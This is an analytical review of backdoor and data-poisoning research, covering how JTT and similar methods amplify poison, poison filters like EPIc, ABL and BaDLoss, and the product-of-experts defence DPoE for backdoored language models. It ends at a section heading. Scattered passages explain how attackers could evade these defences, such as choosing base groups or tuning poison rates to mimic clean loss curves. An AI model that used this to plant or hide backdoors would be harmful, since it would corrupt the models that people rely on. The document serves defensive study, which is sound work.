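By the same calculation, upweighting raises the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 12.4%, so the attacker's images gain almost exactly as much as the group the method is meant to help. Their new share is also close to the 11.4% they would get from reweighting by the true background labels.

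### How much the attacker gains

To measure the effect of this amplification, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared three versions of each method. The *standard* version is unmodified. In the *ideal* version, they removed all the poison from the flagged set by hand, and in the *worst* version they put all of it in. All rows below except the last show JTT.

| Dataset, attack | Attack success: ideal | Standard | Worst | Worst-group accuracy: ideal | Standard |
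|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 0.5% | 20.4% | 20.9% | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| Waterbirds, subpopulation | 0.8% | 31.4% | 24.0% | 82.3% | 61.6% |
| Waterbirds, gradient matching | 13.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 75.9% | 76.1% |
| CelebA, backdoor | 0.3% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 79.2% | 79.3% |
| Waterbirds, backdoor (GEORGE) | 0.4% | 15.8% | 16.5% | 79.3% | 77.3% |

For both backdoors, the standard case is about as bad as the worst case, as expected when the methods flag nearly all the poison anyway. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy is almost the same in the standard and ideal cases, so it does not reveal the backdoor.

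The evidence on gradient matching is much weaker. With five target images and three runs, the success rates of 20.0% and 13.3% differ by only one misclassified image, three against two. With 100 targets the rates were 8.6% and 5.6%, so amplification probably helps this attack a little, but much less than it helps the backdoor.

In the ideal case, the training set still contains one copy of each poisoned image, but the copies of everything else make the set about eight times larger, so the poison's share falls from 1% to about 0.12%. The contrast between 20.4% and 0.5% therefore compares a poison share of 10.8% with one of 0.12%, and neither is the 1% that ordinary training would use. There is no ERM baseline for the backdoor, so the results show that amplifying the poison is harmful, but not that JTT makes a backdoor more successful than ordinary training would.

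The subpopulation attack was also tested on ERM, and the comparison clearly shows that the damage comes from JTT. On CelebA with 1% poison, the attack success rate (here, the relative loss of accuracy on the targeted group) was 14.1% with JTT and 0.1% with ERM. With 2% poison, it was 46.8% with JTT and 0.3% with ERM. JTT's worst-group accuracy was then 48.2%, compared with 45.6% for ERM, so the attack had removed nearly all of JTT's benefit. With 0.05% poison, JTT and ERM were equally safe.

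### Poison rate, copies, model size and base group

With JTT, the backdoor's success rate on Waterbirds rose steeply with the amount of poison. It was 3.5% at a poison rate of 0.4% (about 19 images), 9.6% at 0.6%, 16.8% at 0.8% and 59.8% at 2%. The last figure has a standard deviation of 45.9 points, so the attack must have worked almost completely in some runs and hardly at all in others. In the ideal case, the success rate never exceeded 0.6%.

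It would be natural to expect more copies to help the attacker, but with JTT the opposite happened over most of the range:

| Copies of each flagged image | Poison's share of second training set (calculated) | Attack success rate | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.7% | 66.6% | 72.3% |
| 50 | 9.8% | 28.8% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 10.8% | 20.4% | 78.0% |
| 150 | 11.2% | 29.4% | 64.6% |

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues call the strong attacks at 20 and 50 copies surprising and do not explain them. The poison's share evidently does not determine the attack's success by itself. On CelebA, where JTT used 50 copies, the poison's share was about 7.5%, lower than on Waterbirds, yet the backdoor succeeded 97.7% of the time. CelebA is 34 times larger than Waterbirds, so 1% of it is about 1,600 poisoned faces instead of 48 birds. A rule may be easier to learn from many different images than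 from many copies of a few.

Changing how long the identification model trains did not prevent the attack. The attack success rate on Waterbirds was 45.7% with 40 epochs and between 17.7% and 29.5% with 60 to 200. With a larger network, ResNet-50, the rate rose to 70.6%, compared with 0.9% in the ideal case. Training ResNet-50 from scratch gave a rate of 34.5%, compared with 5.8% in the ideal case, but these models had worst-group accuracies of about 40% and would be of little use.

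The attacker's choice of *base group*, the group that supplies the images to be poisoned, can matter more than any of this. On CelebA the researchers poisoned each group in turn:

| Base group | Average loss without poison | Attack success rate with JTT |
|---|---|---|
| Men, not blond | 0.07 | 97.7% |
| Women, not blond | 0.16 | 97.4% |
| Women, blond | 0.79 | 91.2% |
| Men, blond | 1.90 | 0.1% |

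A plausible explanation for the exception is that a model that relies on gender already tends to classify blond men as not blond. When an attacker gives them that false label, it matches the model's prediction, so JTT has no error to flag. Poisoning any of the other three groups works well, so an attacker can easily avoid the exception. An attacker who ignored the groups and poisoned images from one hair-colour class reached 90.7% or 97.3%, depending on the class.

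### A theorem about high-loss examples

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an identification model has a higher loss on poison than on any legitimate group. They consider two labels and two values of the spurious attribute. Let $p_g$ be the average probability that the identification model gives to the correct label on group *g*. The attacker takes images from *g* and flips their labels. Let $p^*_g$ be the average probability of the false label on those images. Since the two probabilities sum to one for every image,

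$$p^*_g = 1 - p_g$$

Let *m* be the group with the highest $p_g$, with no ties. Assume $p_m > p^*_g$ for every group *g*, meaning the model is more confident about its best group than about any false label. By the lemma, poison made from group *m* has a lower average probability than every legitimate group.

For every *g*, the assumption gives $p_m > 1 - p_g$. Rearranging gives $p_g > 1 - p_m$, and the right-hand side is $p^*_m$.

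The lemma therefore restates its assumption, and its value depends on whether that assumption is realistic. The CelebA losses suggest that it is. An average probability is at least exp(−average loss), so $p_g$ is at least 0.93 for men who are not blond and at least 0.15 for blond men, the worst group. These bounds add up to more than one, as the assumption requires. Non-blond men falsely labelled "blond" would then get an average probability of at most 0.07 for that label, lower than real blond men get.

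Theorem 4.2 extends the comparison from averages to individual examples. Let $\mu_p$ and $\mu_c$ be the average probabilities for the poison and for a clean group. Assume that the probabilities have the same standard deviation σ in both and that the two examples being compared are independent. If

$$\sigma \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}}-1}\;\cdot\;\frac{\mu_c-\mu_p}{2}$$

then a random clean example has a lower loss than a random poisoned one with probability greater than 1 − ε. The proof places a cut halfway between the two averages and uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity strays far to one side of its mean, to bound how often an example falls on the wrong side.

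The condition on σ is strict. For ε = 10%, the standard deviation can be at most about 12% of the gap between the averages. With a gap of 0.08, the smallest consistent with the CelebA losses for blond men, σ could be no more than 0.009, and real predictions vary far more than that. The conclusion may still hold, because Cantelli's inequality covers every distribution and is loose for most of them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The assumption of equal variances matters less, since the same proof works for two different variances with a slightly messier bound. Independence is also a mild assumption if the two examples are drawn separately and the identification model is fixed, though the model has trained on both.

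A more serious limitation is that the theorem does not account for the trigger. The equation $p^*_g = 1 - p_g$ requires the poisoned images to look exactly like clean ones from the same group. This describes a subpopulation attack, but a backdoor adds a white square, and once the identification model has learned the square, it gives the false label a high probability. The assumption then fails, so the lemma no longer holds. The result applies to backdoors only while the model treats a landbird with a square like any other landbird. This was nearly true on Waterbirds, since the model misclassified 98.5% of the poisoned images, but it may not be true with more poison or weaker regularization. The theorem also does not cover gradient matching, where the labels are correct.

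Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues call the theorem an impossibility result, because no threshold on the loss can select a minority group without also selecting the poison. That is right for methods that upweight everything above a threshold. But if poison reliably has the highest losses, as the theorem concludes, a defender could delete the examples with the highest losses and upweight those just below them. The difficulty is more likely to be that the losses of poison and minority examples overlap in practice, and that the defender does not know how much poison there is.

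### A poison filter that deletes minorities

Some defences against poisoning find and delete unusual examples, which puts minority groups at risk. EPIc, introduced by Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, uses gradients, which describe how each example would change the network, rather than high losses. After a few epochs of normal training, it chooses representative examples in each class, typically 10% to 30% of the data in total. It assigns every example to the representative with the most similar gradient, then deletes the representatives that have no other examples assigned to them. It repeats this every few epochs.

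Yang and colleagues developed the method mainly for attacks such as gradient matching, in which each poisoned image produces a gradient similar to that of a target image. They found that when a network was trained from scratch, only 8% of the poisoned images made the attack succeed, and these images became isolated early in training. They didn't have the highest losses, so deleting high-loss images removed more clean data and missed much of the effective poison. The two-threshold rule suggested above would therefore probably fail against gradient matching.

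On the image dataset CIFAR-10, EPIc lowered the success rate of the gradient matching attack from 45% to 1%, while test accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. The only backdoor in these tests was Sleeper Agent, whose poisoned images do not show the trigger. Its success rate fell from 78.5% to 11.6%, and accuracy fell by about six points.

A waterbird on land is isolated too, because few other images affect the network in the same way. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran EPIc on poisoned Waterbirds and CelebA, it deleted the smallest group at about the same rate as the poison, in the end almost completely, and deleted far fewer images from the large groups. To see how much this mattered, they compared EPIc with a version that they prevented from deleting any minority images. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds under the backdoor attack was 55.8% with ordinary EPIc and 59.0% with the protected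 version, a difference well within the variation between runs. On a tenth of CelebA it was much larger, but it shrank as the dataset grew:

| Share of CelebA used | Worst-group accuracy, minority protected | Ordinary EPIc | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.8% | 40.5% | 14.3 |
| 20% | 52.3% | 43.1% | 9.2 |
| 50% | 50.3% | 46.4% | 3.9 |
| 100% | 45.9% | 43.6% | 2.3 |

On the full dataset, the gap is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure, although the researchers describe it as persistent. Most of the change comes from the protected version getting worse. The clearest evidence of harm therefore comes from the smallest sample.

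Defences for federated learning had a larger effect. In federated learning, many users train copies of a model on their own data and send in the updates. Taking the median of these updates instead of the mean left average accuracy on a clean Waterbirds-style evaluation almost unchanged but lowered worst-group accuracy by 23.7 points. Discarding the most extreme values before averaging lowered worst-group accuracy by 45.7 points and average accuracy by 10.6 points. *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias*, a separate evaluation, likewise found that many defences increased robustness to poisoning but reduced fairness between subpopulations.

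### Using both at once

EPIc is meant to find poisoned examples and JTT to find minority-group examples, so combining them might help. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues used EPIc to list suspected poison on Waterbirds and removed those images from JTT's error set, so that JTT would not copy them. The list grows as EPIc runs for longer.

| When EPIc stops | Attack success rate | Worst-group accuracy |
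|---|---|---|
| Not used | 20.4% | 78.0% |
| Epoch 3 | 14.8% | 76.5% |
| Epoch 5 | 6.7% | 73.4% |
| Epoch 7 | 0.9% | 42.3% |
| Perfect list of the poison | 0.5% | 81.4% |

The researchers consider the attempt unsuccessful, since reducing the attack success rate below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. Stopping at epoch 5 was a better compromise, removing two-thirds of the attack's success while lowering worst-group accuracy by less than five points, although average accuracy also fell, from 86.7% to 82.8%. But a defender could not find this setting without measuring the attack success rate, which requires the trigger. Guessing could greatly reduce worst-group accuracy, which dropped sharply between epochs 5 and 7.

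Filtering inputs after training did not work well either. STRIP flags an input as triggered if the model's predictions stay unusually certain when the input is disturbed. In a test on a model trained with JTT, no threshold flagged triggered images without also flagging clean ones. The researchers suspect that the model's strong regularization made its predictions uncertain for all inputs.

### Other signs of a difficult example

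Many methods look for minority examples without using the loss directly. One runs the same network several times with *dropout*, which switches off random units, and upweights the images on which the runs disagree. Another trains an ensemble of networks and looks for disagreement among them. A third compares an early-stopped network with a fully trained one. A contrastive method draws together the representations of images that share a label but received different predictions. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect all of these methods to amplify poison, because different measures of difficulty tend to agree, but they did not test this.

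The expectation seems reasonable for a small amount of poison that a network struggles to fit. It is less certain for a trigger that the network learns quickly, since ensemble members that had all learned the white square would agree on the attacker's label. The choice of method could matter here, because measures of difficulty that correlate in general may still differ on a particular attack.

They did test AFR, but only against a subpopulation attack. With 1% poison, the attack success rate was 14.4% for AFR and 5.3% for ERM. With 0.5%, it was 2.1% for AFR and 1.0% for ERM. (The dataset is listed as MultiNLI in the text but as CelebA in the table's caption. ERM's worst-group accuracy of 68% to 70% fits MultiNLI much better.) AFR amplified this attack too, but by a factor of two or three, far less than JTT did on CelebA.

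All these methods help the attacker only if poison is hard to learn. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues believe that defences that assume poison is easy to learn would not harm minority groups in the same way. They also expect such defences to fail against an attacker who can add only a few images, because a network may not learn the backdoor early enough for the poison to stand out.

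## Treating the easiest examples as the suspects

JTT amplified the backdoor on Waterbirds because the poison was hard to learn. Other defences assume the opposite, that a trigger is a simpler pattern than a bird, so they treat the examples with the lowest loss as suspicious. How hard poison is to learn depends mainly on how much of it there is and how strong the trigger is.

### A network trained to be biased

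In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) measured when a shortcut does harm. Their Colored MNIST dataset pairs each handwritten digit with a colour, and 99% of the images follow this pairing. A network trained to recognise the digit reached only 50.3% accuracy on images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the correlation. When the task was to recognise the colour, with the digit as the possible shortcut, accuracy was almost perfect with or without the correlation in training. The shortcut did harm only when it was easier to learn than the task. In the harmful case, the loss on images that fit the shortcut quickly fell to zero, while the loss on counterexamples first rose and later began to fall.

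Learning from Failure (LfF) uses this difference by training two networks side by side. The first is deliberately biased. Its loss is the *generalized cross-entropy*

$$\text{GCE}(p,y) = \frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0<q\le 1$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the example's label. As *q* approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −ln $p_y$. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. With *q* = 0.7, the factor is 0.93 for an image whose label already has probability 0.9, but 0.20 for one at 0.1. Images that the network already fits therefore have more influence than usual, and exceptions have less.

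The second network, which is the one to keep, trains with ordinary cross-entropy (CE) and gives each example the weight

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\text{CE}(f_D(x),y)}$$

where $f_B$ is the biased network and $f_D$ the second one. The following weights, calculated from the formula, show what this could mean for a poisoned image:

| Training image | Probability of its label, biased network | Second network | Weight |
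|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned landbird, biased network has learned the trigger | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.014 |
| Poisoned landbird, biased network has not learned it | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Real waterbird on land | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

LfF would give the poison almost no weight in the first case and amplify it in the second, as JTT does. Even in the first case the weight is not zero, and it rises towards one half if the second network fits the poisoned image as well as the first network does. Nam and colleagues also assume that the training data contain counterexamples for the second network to learn from. A standard backdoor attack provides none, so the weights reduce the training signal for learning the trigger but add none for ignoring it.

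The LfF experiments did not include backdoors. LfF raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0% on Colored MNIST, and from 22.7% to 41.4% on a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class usually came with a particular kind of image corruption. When the first network used ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy on the two datasets was 49.9% and 25.2%. An ordinary network also learns part of the real task, so its errors are a poor guide to the shortcut.

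### Isolating the easy examples and unlearning them

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, applied the idea directly to backdoors. For each of nine attacks, they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and trained a small network on it. The average loss always fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and for six attacks the loss on poisoned images was close to zero after two epochs.

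Simply deleting low-loss images did not work well. Some poisoned images still had a high loss, and after about 20 epochs many clean images had a low one. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) therefore widens the gap first, and then uses the isolated images to remove the backdoor:

1. Train for 20 epochs with a loss that discourages the network from fitting any image too well.
2. Isolate the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which is 500 of the 50,000.
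3. Train normally on the whole dataset for 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy.
4. Train for 20 more epochs at a very low learning rate, now *raising* the loss on the isolated images.

The first step uses *local gradient ascent*, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LGA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot \ell\,\big]$$

With γ = 0.5, training lowers an image's loss until the model gives its label a probability of about 61%. Below that loss, the sign changes and training pushes the loss back up. This applies to poisoned images too, so the formula alone does not explain why they end up with the lowest losses. Li and colleagues argue that the loss on poisoned images drops too quickly for the threshold to stop it. Their measurements support this explanation. With BadNets poison, only 26% of the isolated images were poisoned without the sign change, compared with 100% with it.

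The last step minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{D}_c}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{D}_b}[\ell]$$

where $\hat{D}_b$ is the isolated set and $\hat{D}_c$ is everything else. At 10% poison, $\hat{D}_c$ still contains 4,500 poisoned images, nine times as many as the isolated set. But each term is an average, so the remaining poison makes up only 9% of the first term, while the isolated poison makes up all of the second. If the network treats all poisoned images alike, the push to unlearn the trigger is about 11 times as strong as the push to keep it. In effect, ABL uses the attacker's own images as evidence *against* the target label, which partly makes up for the missing counterexamples.

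These are some of the results on CIFAR-10 at 10% poison:

| Attack | Attack success before | After ABL | Clean accuracy before | After ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small grid) | 100% | 3.0% | 85.4% | 86.1% |
| Blend (pattern over the whole image) | 100% | 16.2% | 84.5% | 84.1% |
| Dynamic (trigger varies between images) | 100% | 18.5% | 83.9% | 85.3% |
| SIG (clean-label, faint stripes) | 99.5% | 0.1% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
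| Average of ten attacks | 97.7% | 7.7% | 83.6% | 84.8% |

The gain in clean accuracy is misleading because the researchers used data augmentation (random crops, flips and cut-outs) with ABL but not with the undefended networks. On entirely clean data, ABL reached 88.4%, slightly below the 89.1% of ordinary training.

### The cost of isolating the wrong images

ABL can work even if it misses most of the poisoned images, but nearly all the images it isolates must be poisoned. At 26% purity, 370 of the 500 isolated images would be clean, and the last step would teach the network to misclassify them. Isolating more images lowered the attack success rate further but reduced clean accuracy, because more clean images ended up in the isolated set.

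A defence that deletes the suspects and retrains has the opposite requirement. It can tolerate many false alarms if the dataset is large enough, but few misses. When Li and colleagues deleted the isolated 1% and retrained from scratch, BadNets still succeeded 100% of the time, because they had missed poison that made up 9% of the original dataset. When they deleted 20%, at least half of it clean, the attack's success rate fell to 11.2% and clean accuracy was 86.0%.

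ABL also worked at a poison rate of 1%. The success rate of BadNets fell from 99.5% to 3.0%, and that of the Dynamic attack from 99.9% to 13.4%. So a low poison *rate* does not by itself make poison too hard to isolate. But in CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, ten times as many as in the Waterbirds experiments.

### Why poison can be easy or hard

A small linear model helps to reconcile these results with the Waterbirds experiments. The calculation is a derivation, not an experiment. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that the bird supplies a feature of size *a*, positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds. The trigger supplies a separate feature of size *b*. A share *r* of the training set consists of landbirds with the trigger and the label "waterbird". Under logistic loss, with all weights starting at zero, the model's support for each image's given label initially grows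 in proportion to

$$\text{clean: } a^2(1-2r), \qquad \text{poisoned: } b^2r - a^2(1-2r)$$

The poisoned images have a negative term because everything the model learns about birds counts against their false label. They are easier than clean images only if

$$\frac{b^2}{a^2} > \frac{2(1-2r)}{r}$$

For poisoned images to be easier than clean ones, the trigger feature has to be more than 4 times as strong as the bird feature at 10% poison, and 14 times as strong at 1%. In a clean-label attack, the bird also supports the label, so support grows at $a^2+b^2r$ for poisoned images and $a^2$ for clean ones. The poisoned images are then easier at any poisoning rate, provided that the attacker has not obscured the bird.

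Stopping time matters because the balance changes during training. Once the model classifies most clean images confidently, they contribute little to the gradient and the misclassified poison contributes more. The poison's loss can therefore rise at first and fall later, like the loss on the counterexamples in Colored MNIST. Strong regularization can keep the trigger's weight too small to outweigh the bird's. The choice of network can change how strong each feature is initially, and pretraining on ImageNet probably makes birds easier to recognise.

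The Waterbirds experiments used 48 poisoned images and a pretrained, strongly regularized network whose training was stopped early. ABL's main experiments used 5,000 poisoned images and much weaker regularization. As might be expected from such different setups, the poison was hard to learn in the first and easy to learn in the second. Because the setups differ in several ways at once, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

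The evidence that the amount of poison matters is more direct. Li and colleagues found that the loss on BadNets images fell faster at a 5% poison rate than at 1%, and faster still at 10%. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) report in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* that a faint noise pattern was harder to learn than ordinary CIFAR-10 images at a low poison rate but easier at a high one. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes a similar reversal in models that match images with captions, measured with a score based on the geometry of the model's representations rather than the loss. Poisoned examples tended to score higher than clean ones at low rates, but at 10% they all scored lower.

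### Correlations from a handful of examples

A network can learn a trigger from far fewer images than these defences need. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a pattern to a few correctly labelled images of one class, in training sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how many became noticeably more likely to be assigned to that class. With a random pattern over the whole image, one to three training examples were enough to increase this number significantly. Small, localised patterns generally had less effect.

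A noticeable change in probability is far from a reliable backdoor. Accuracy on test images with the pattern began to fall further only at around 10 to 100 examples. The effect also occurred with natural features. In a dataset of objects photographed in different settings, adding ten images of one class in a new setting, such as autumn or grass, significantly increased mistaken predictions of that class in five of nine trials. Stronger weight decay and random input noise both reduced the learned correlation but did not remove it completely.

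Such small numbers are a problem for isolation even if every poisoned image ranks first by loss. With 10 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, at most 2% of the 500 images ABL isolates would be poisoned, so the unlearning step would act almost entirely on clean images. A defender could isolate fewer images, but would need to know roughly how many the attacker had added.

Not every model learns a backdoor from so little poisoned data. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested three triggers on LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. At a poison rate of 0.1%, all three had an attack success rate of zero.

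Triggers that are slow to learn create a different problem. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) built two versions of a dataset of scenes with added objects. In the fast version, each type of scene usually came with one kind of object, such as a golf ball. In the slow version, the object was one of three related kinds, such as a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 63.5% on the fast version but 55.8% on the slow one. SPARE, another method that infers groups, fell from 66.3% to 62.2%, although a third, EIIL, did slightly better on the slow version.

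Their reason is that a network that learns a shortcut slowly also relies on the real features from early on, so its early predictions no longer separate the groups cleanly. An attacker might exploit this by varying the trigger to make it slower to learn. In the experiments with ABL, however, the network learned the varying trigger of the Dynamic attack within about two epochs, so variation alone does not guarantee slow learning.

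### Several triggers at once

A dataset collected from the internet could contain poison from several attackers. Alex and colleagues put seven triggers into CIFAR-10 at once, each with its own target label, poisoning about 8% of the images. Clean accuracy was 91.8%, about the same as with a single trigger, and most of the backdoors worked. When each trigger was tested alone, models had learned some faster than clean data and others more slowly, so no single cut-off for low or high loss could be expected to catch them all.

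One trigger can also make another more effective. On a dataset of German traffic signs, a one-pixel trigger had a success rate of 1% on its own but 93% alongside other triggers. The researchers suspect that a larger trigger in the same corner trained the network to respond to that part of the image.

Their defence, BaDLoss, looks for unusual losses in either direction. It requires 250 images that the defender knows to be clean. It trains a network for 30 epochs and records the loss of every image after each epoch, which gives each image a loss curve $s_i$. The anomaly score is the average distance to the 50 most similar curves among the known clean images:

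$$A_i = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{g\in N_{50}(s_i)} \lVert s_i-g\rVert_2$$

BaDLoss deletes the 40% of images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. The table compares it with a version of ABL when all seven triggers were present:

| Trigger | Attack success, no defence | ABL variant | BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 91.6% | 94.0% | 1.7% |
| Single pixel | 35.0% | 71.3% | 0.9% |
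| Blended random noise | 99.3% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Blended fixed pattern | 96.7% | 99.9% | 4.3% |
| Stripes (clean-label) | 45.4% | 62.9% | 33.5% |
| Narcissus (optimized trigger, 25 images) | 99.9% | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Frequency pattern | 100.0% | 14.9% | 1.4% |
| *Clean accuracy* | *91.8%* | *90.7%* | *88.4%* |

This is only a partial test of ABL, because Alex and colleagues found its unlearning step unstable and instead deleted the 15% of images with the lowest loss and retrained. The instability is plausible, since cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an objective that rewards raising it has no minimum. But replacing unlearning with deletion also removed ABL's tolerance for missed poison. Deleting easy clean images makes any missed poison a larger share of the remaining data, which may have helped the single-pixel trigger.

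BaDLoss was less convincing against one trigger at a time. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the average attack success rate from 79.2% to 4.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.1%. On the traffic signs, the average attack success rate was 32.7%, compared with 9.7% for Neural Cleanse, an older defence that reconstructs the trigger. BaDLoss also deletes 40% of the training data, so if 8% of the data is poisoned, at least four-fifths of the deleted images are clean. The researchers warn that small groups are especially likely to have unusual loss curves, so the waterbirds on land might be among the first images deleted.

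An attacker who knows about BaDLoss can try to make the poison's loss curve look normal. If a trigger is harder to learn than clean data at low poison rates and easier at high ones, the two should be about equally hard at some rate in between. In the linear model, that rate is about 1.9% for a trigger feature 10 times as strong as the bird feature. Learning both at the same speed at the start does not guarantee matching loss curves over 30 epochs, but Alex and colleagues acknowledge that a careful choice of trigger and poison rate could defeat their method.

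### Results from 2026

More recent tests suggest that ABL's success in 2021 was specific to attacks whose triggers are learned quickly. *RPP* (2026) proposes a detector for poisoned examples and compares it with ABL. ABL flagged 86.4% of the poison from BadNets, but only 50.2% from Adap-Blend, an attack designed to evade detection, and 20.3% from Sleeper Agent. An isolated set that misses most of the poison can still be useful if it contains few clean images. But against Narcissus, ABL flagged 1.8% of the poisoned images and 2.8% of the clean ones, so its isolated set contained a lower share of poison than the full dataset.

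One response is to make the poison easier to learn before isolating it. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) observes that most low-loss examples are poisoned but some clean ones have similar losses. Its method keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss and makes the network unlearn the other half, which leaves even more of the poison with a low loss. Further rounds of splitting concentrate the poison and produce a strongly backdoored reference model, which then filters the original dataset. If no poison is lost, three halvings raise a poison rate of 1% to 8%, a range in which triggers are usually much easier to learn. But the first split has to work at the original rate, and if the poison is harder to learn than the clean data at that rate, the method would discard the poison instead of concentrating it.

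*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a separate branch to the network to capture the easy patterns. The branch captured backdoors faster as the poison rate rose. At 1% poison, the method still blocked most of the effect of BadNets and Blend, but clean accuracy was lower than at higher rates because these weak triggers were harder to distinguish from ordinary easy-to-learn features.

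## Training against a weak model that absorbs the trigger

Learning from Failure uses a biased network only to weight the training examples for a second network. *Product-of-experts* debiasing also combines the biased model's predictions with the main model's during training, so the main model has little left to learn from examples whose labels the biased model can already predict from the shortcut. In several backdoor defences, a weak model absorbs the trigger in the same way during training, and the defender then discards that model.

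### The product and its gradient

For some training example, let *b* be the label probabilities from the bias-only model and *p* those from the main model. Training uses the combined prediction

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + \beta \log b)$$

which, for β = 1, multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. A larger β gives the bias-only model more influence. The loss is the usual −ln $\hat{p}_y$ for the given label *y*. At test time, the main model makes its predictions alone.

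The gradient shows what this does. If $z_y$ is the main model's logit (its score before the softmax) for the given label, then

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln \hat{p}_y)}{\partial z_y} = \hat{p}_y - 1$$

In ordinary training the gradient would be $p_y - 1$. Suppose a film review contains a trigger, the weak model gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.99, and the main model gives it 0.5. With two labels and β = 1, the combined probability is

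$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.5}{0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 0.5} = 0.99$$

The gradient on the main model's target logit therefore has size 0.01 instead of 0.5. The same calculation for other reviews, with the main model always at 0.5, shows where the method could go wrong:

| Training review | Weak model's probability of the given label | Gradient size, ordinary training | Gradient size, product |
|---|---|---|---|
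| Poisoned, weak model has learned the trigger | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Clean, weak model gives both labels equal probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clean, weak model already classifies it well | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Poisoned, weak model has missed the trigger | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

In the third row, the main model loses most of the training signal from a clean review. The last row is worse, because the weak model has learned some sentiment but not the trigger. It therefore gives the false label a low probability, and the product amplifies the training signal from the poisoned review, much as JTT does.

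Like the weights in Learning from Failure, the product weakens the evidence for the trigger but adds none against it. The method relies on the main model ignoring a trigger it has barely learned from.

### Denoised Product of Experts

Liu and colleagues built their defence, Denoised Product of Experts (DPoE), on this formula. Earlier debiasing methods obtained a bias-only model for an unknown bias by training briefly on less than 1% of the data, or by training a small model on all of it. DPoE takes the second approach. Its *trigger-only model* consists of the first few layers of the same kind of pretrained language model as the main model. Both models train together on the combined loss.

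With β = 1, swapping the two models would not change the combined prediction. If the main model learned the trigger first, the weak model would get almost no gradient from the poisoned examples. The weak model is more likely to absorb the trigger only because the two models differ in capacity and learning speed.

Poisoned data can contain false labels, a problem that ordinary debiasing does not have. When a bias-only model accounts for the word "never" in a sentence pair, the pair's label is still correct, so the main model can safely learn from whatever remains. But if an attacker adds the trigger "mb" to a favourable review and labels it negative, the label is wrong for the rest of the review. Until the weak model has fully absorbed the trigger, the main model learns from such examples that praise is negative. At a poison rate of 20%, this can noticeably reduce accuracy on clean data.

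DPoE therefore adds a denoising step, for which Liu and colleagues tried four techniques:

- *R-Drop* runs each example through the main model twice with different units switched off and penalizes differences between the two predictions.
- *Label smoothing* replaces a label's probability of 1 with a slightly lower one and spreads the rest over the other labels.
- *Symmetric cross-entropy* adds a loss term that treats the model's prediction as the truth and measures how far the given label departs from it.
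- *Re-weighting* reduces the weight of examples to which the trigger-only model assigns a label with high confidence.

The first three are general remedies for noisy labels, while re-weighting uses the weak model a second time.

### Choosing settings without clean data

Liu and colleagues choose β and other settings without clean validation data by building a *pseudo-development set* from the poisoned training data. After training, they collect examples whose given label has a probability near 1 under the trigger-only model but below about 0.2 under the main model. These examples are probably poisoned, and those with the opposite pattern are probably clean. A good setting should give the main model low accuracy on the probably poisoned examples, where the labels are presumably the attacker's, and high accuracy on the probably clean ones.

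The test is circular if the same main model both selects the suspicious examples and is tested on them. With two labels, a model that gives the attacker's label a probability below 0.2 always predicts the other label, so its accuracy on the examples it selected is zero by construction. Liu and colleagues justify the procedure with an equation that treats accuracy on the suspicious set as a weighted average of clean accuracy and attack success. The equation assumes that the clean examples in the set are typical, but they were selected because the main model performed poorly on them.

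Graf, Liu and Chen (2024) address part of this problem in *Two Heads are Better than One* by also comparing how many examples each setting flags as poisoned. If one setting flags far fewer than another, its weak model may have missed a trigger, which would then be absent from the pseudo-development set. But they assume that the defender has a small clean dataset for measuring clean accuracy.

### Results on text

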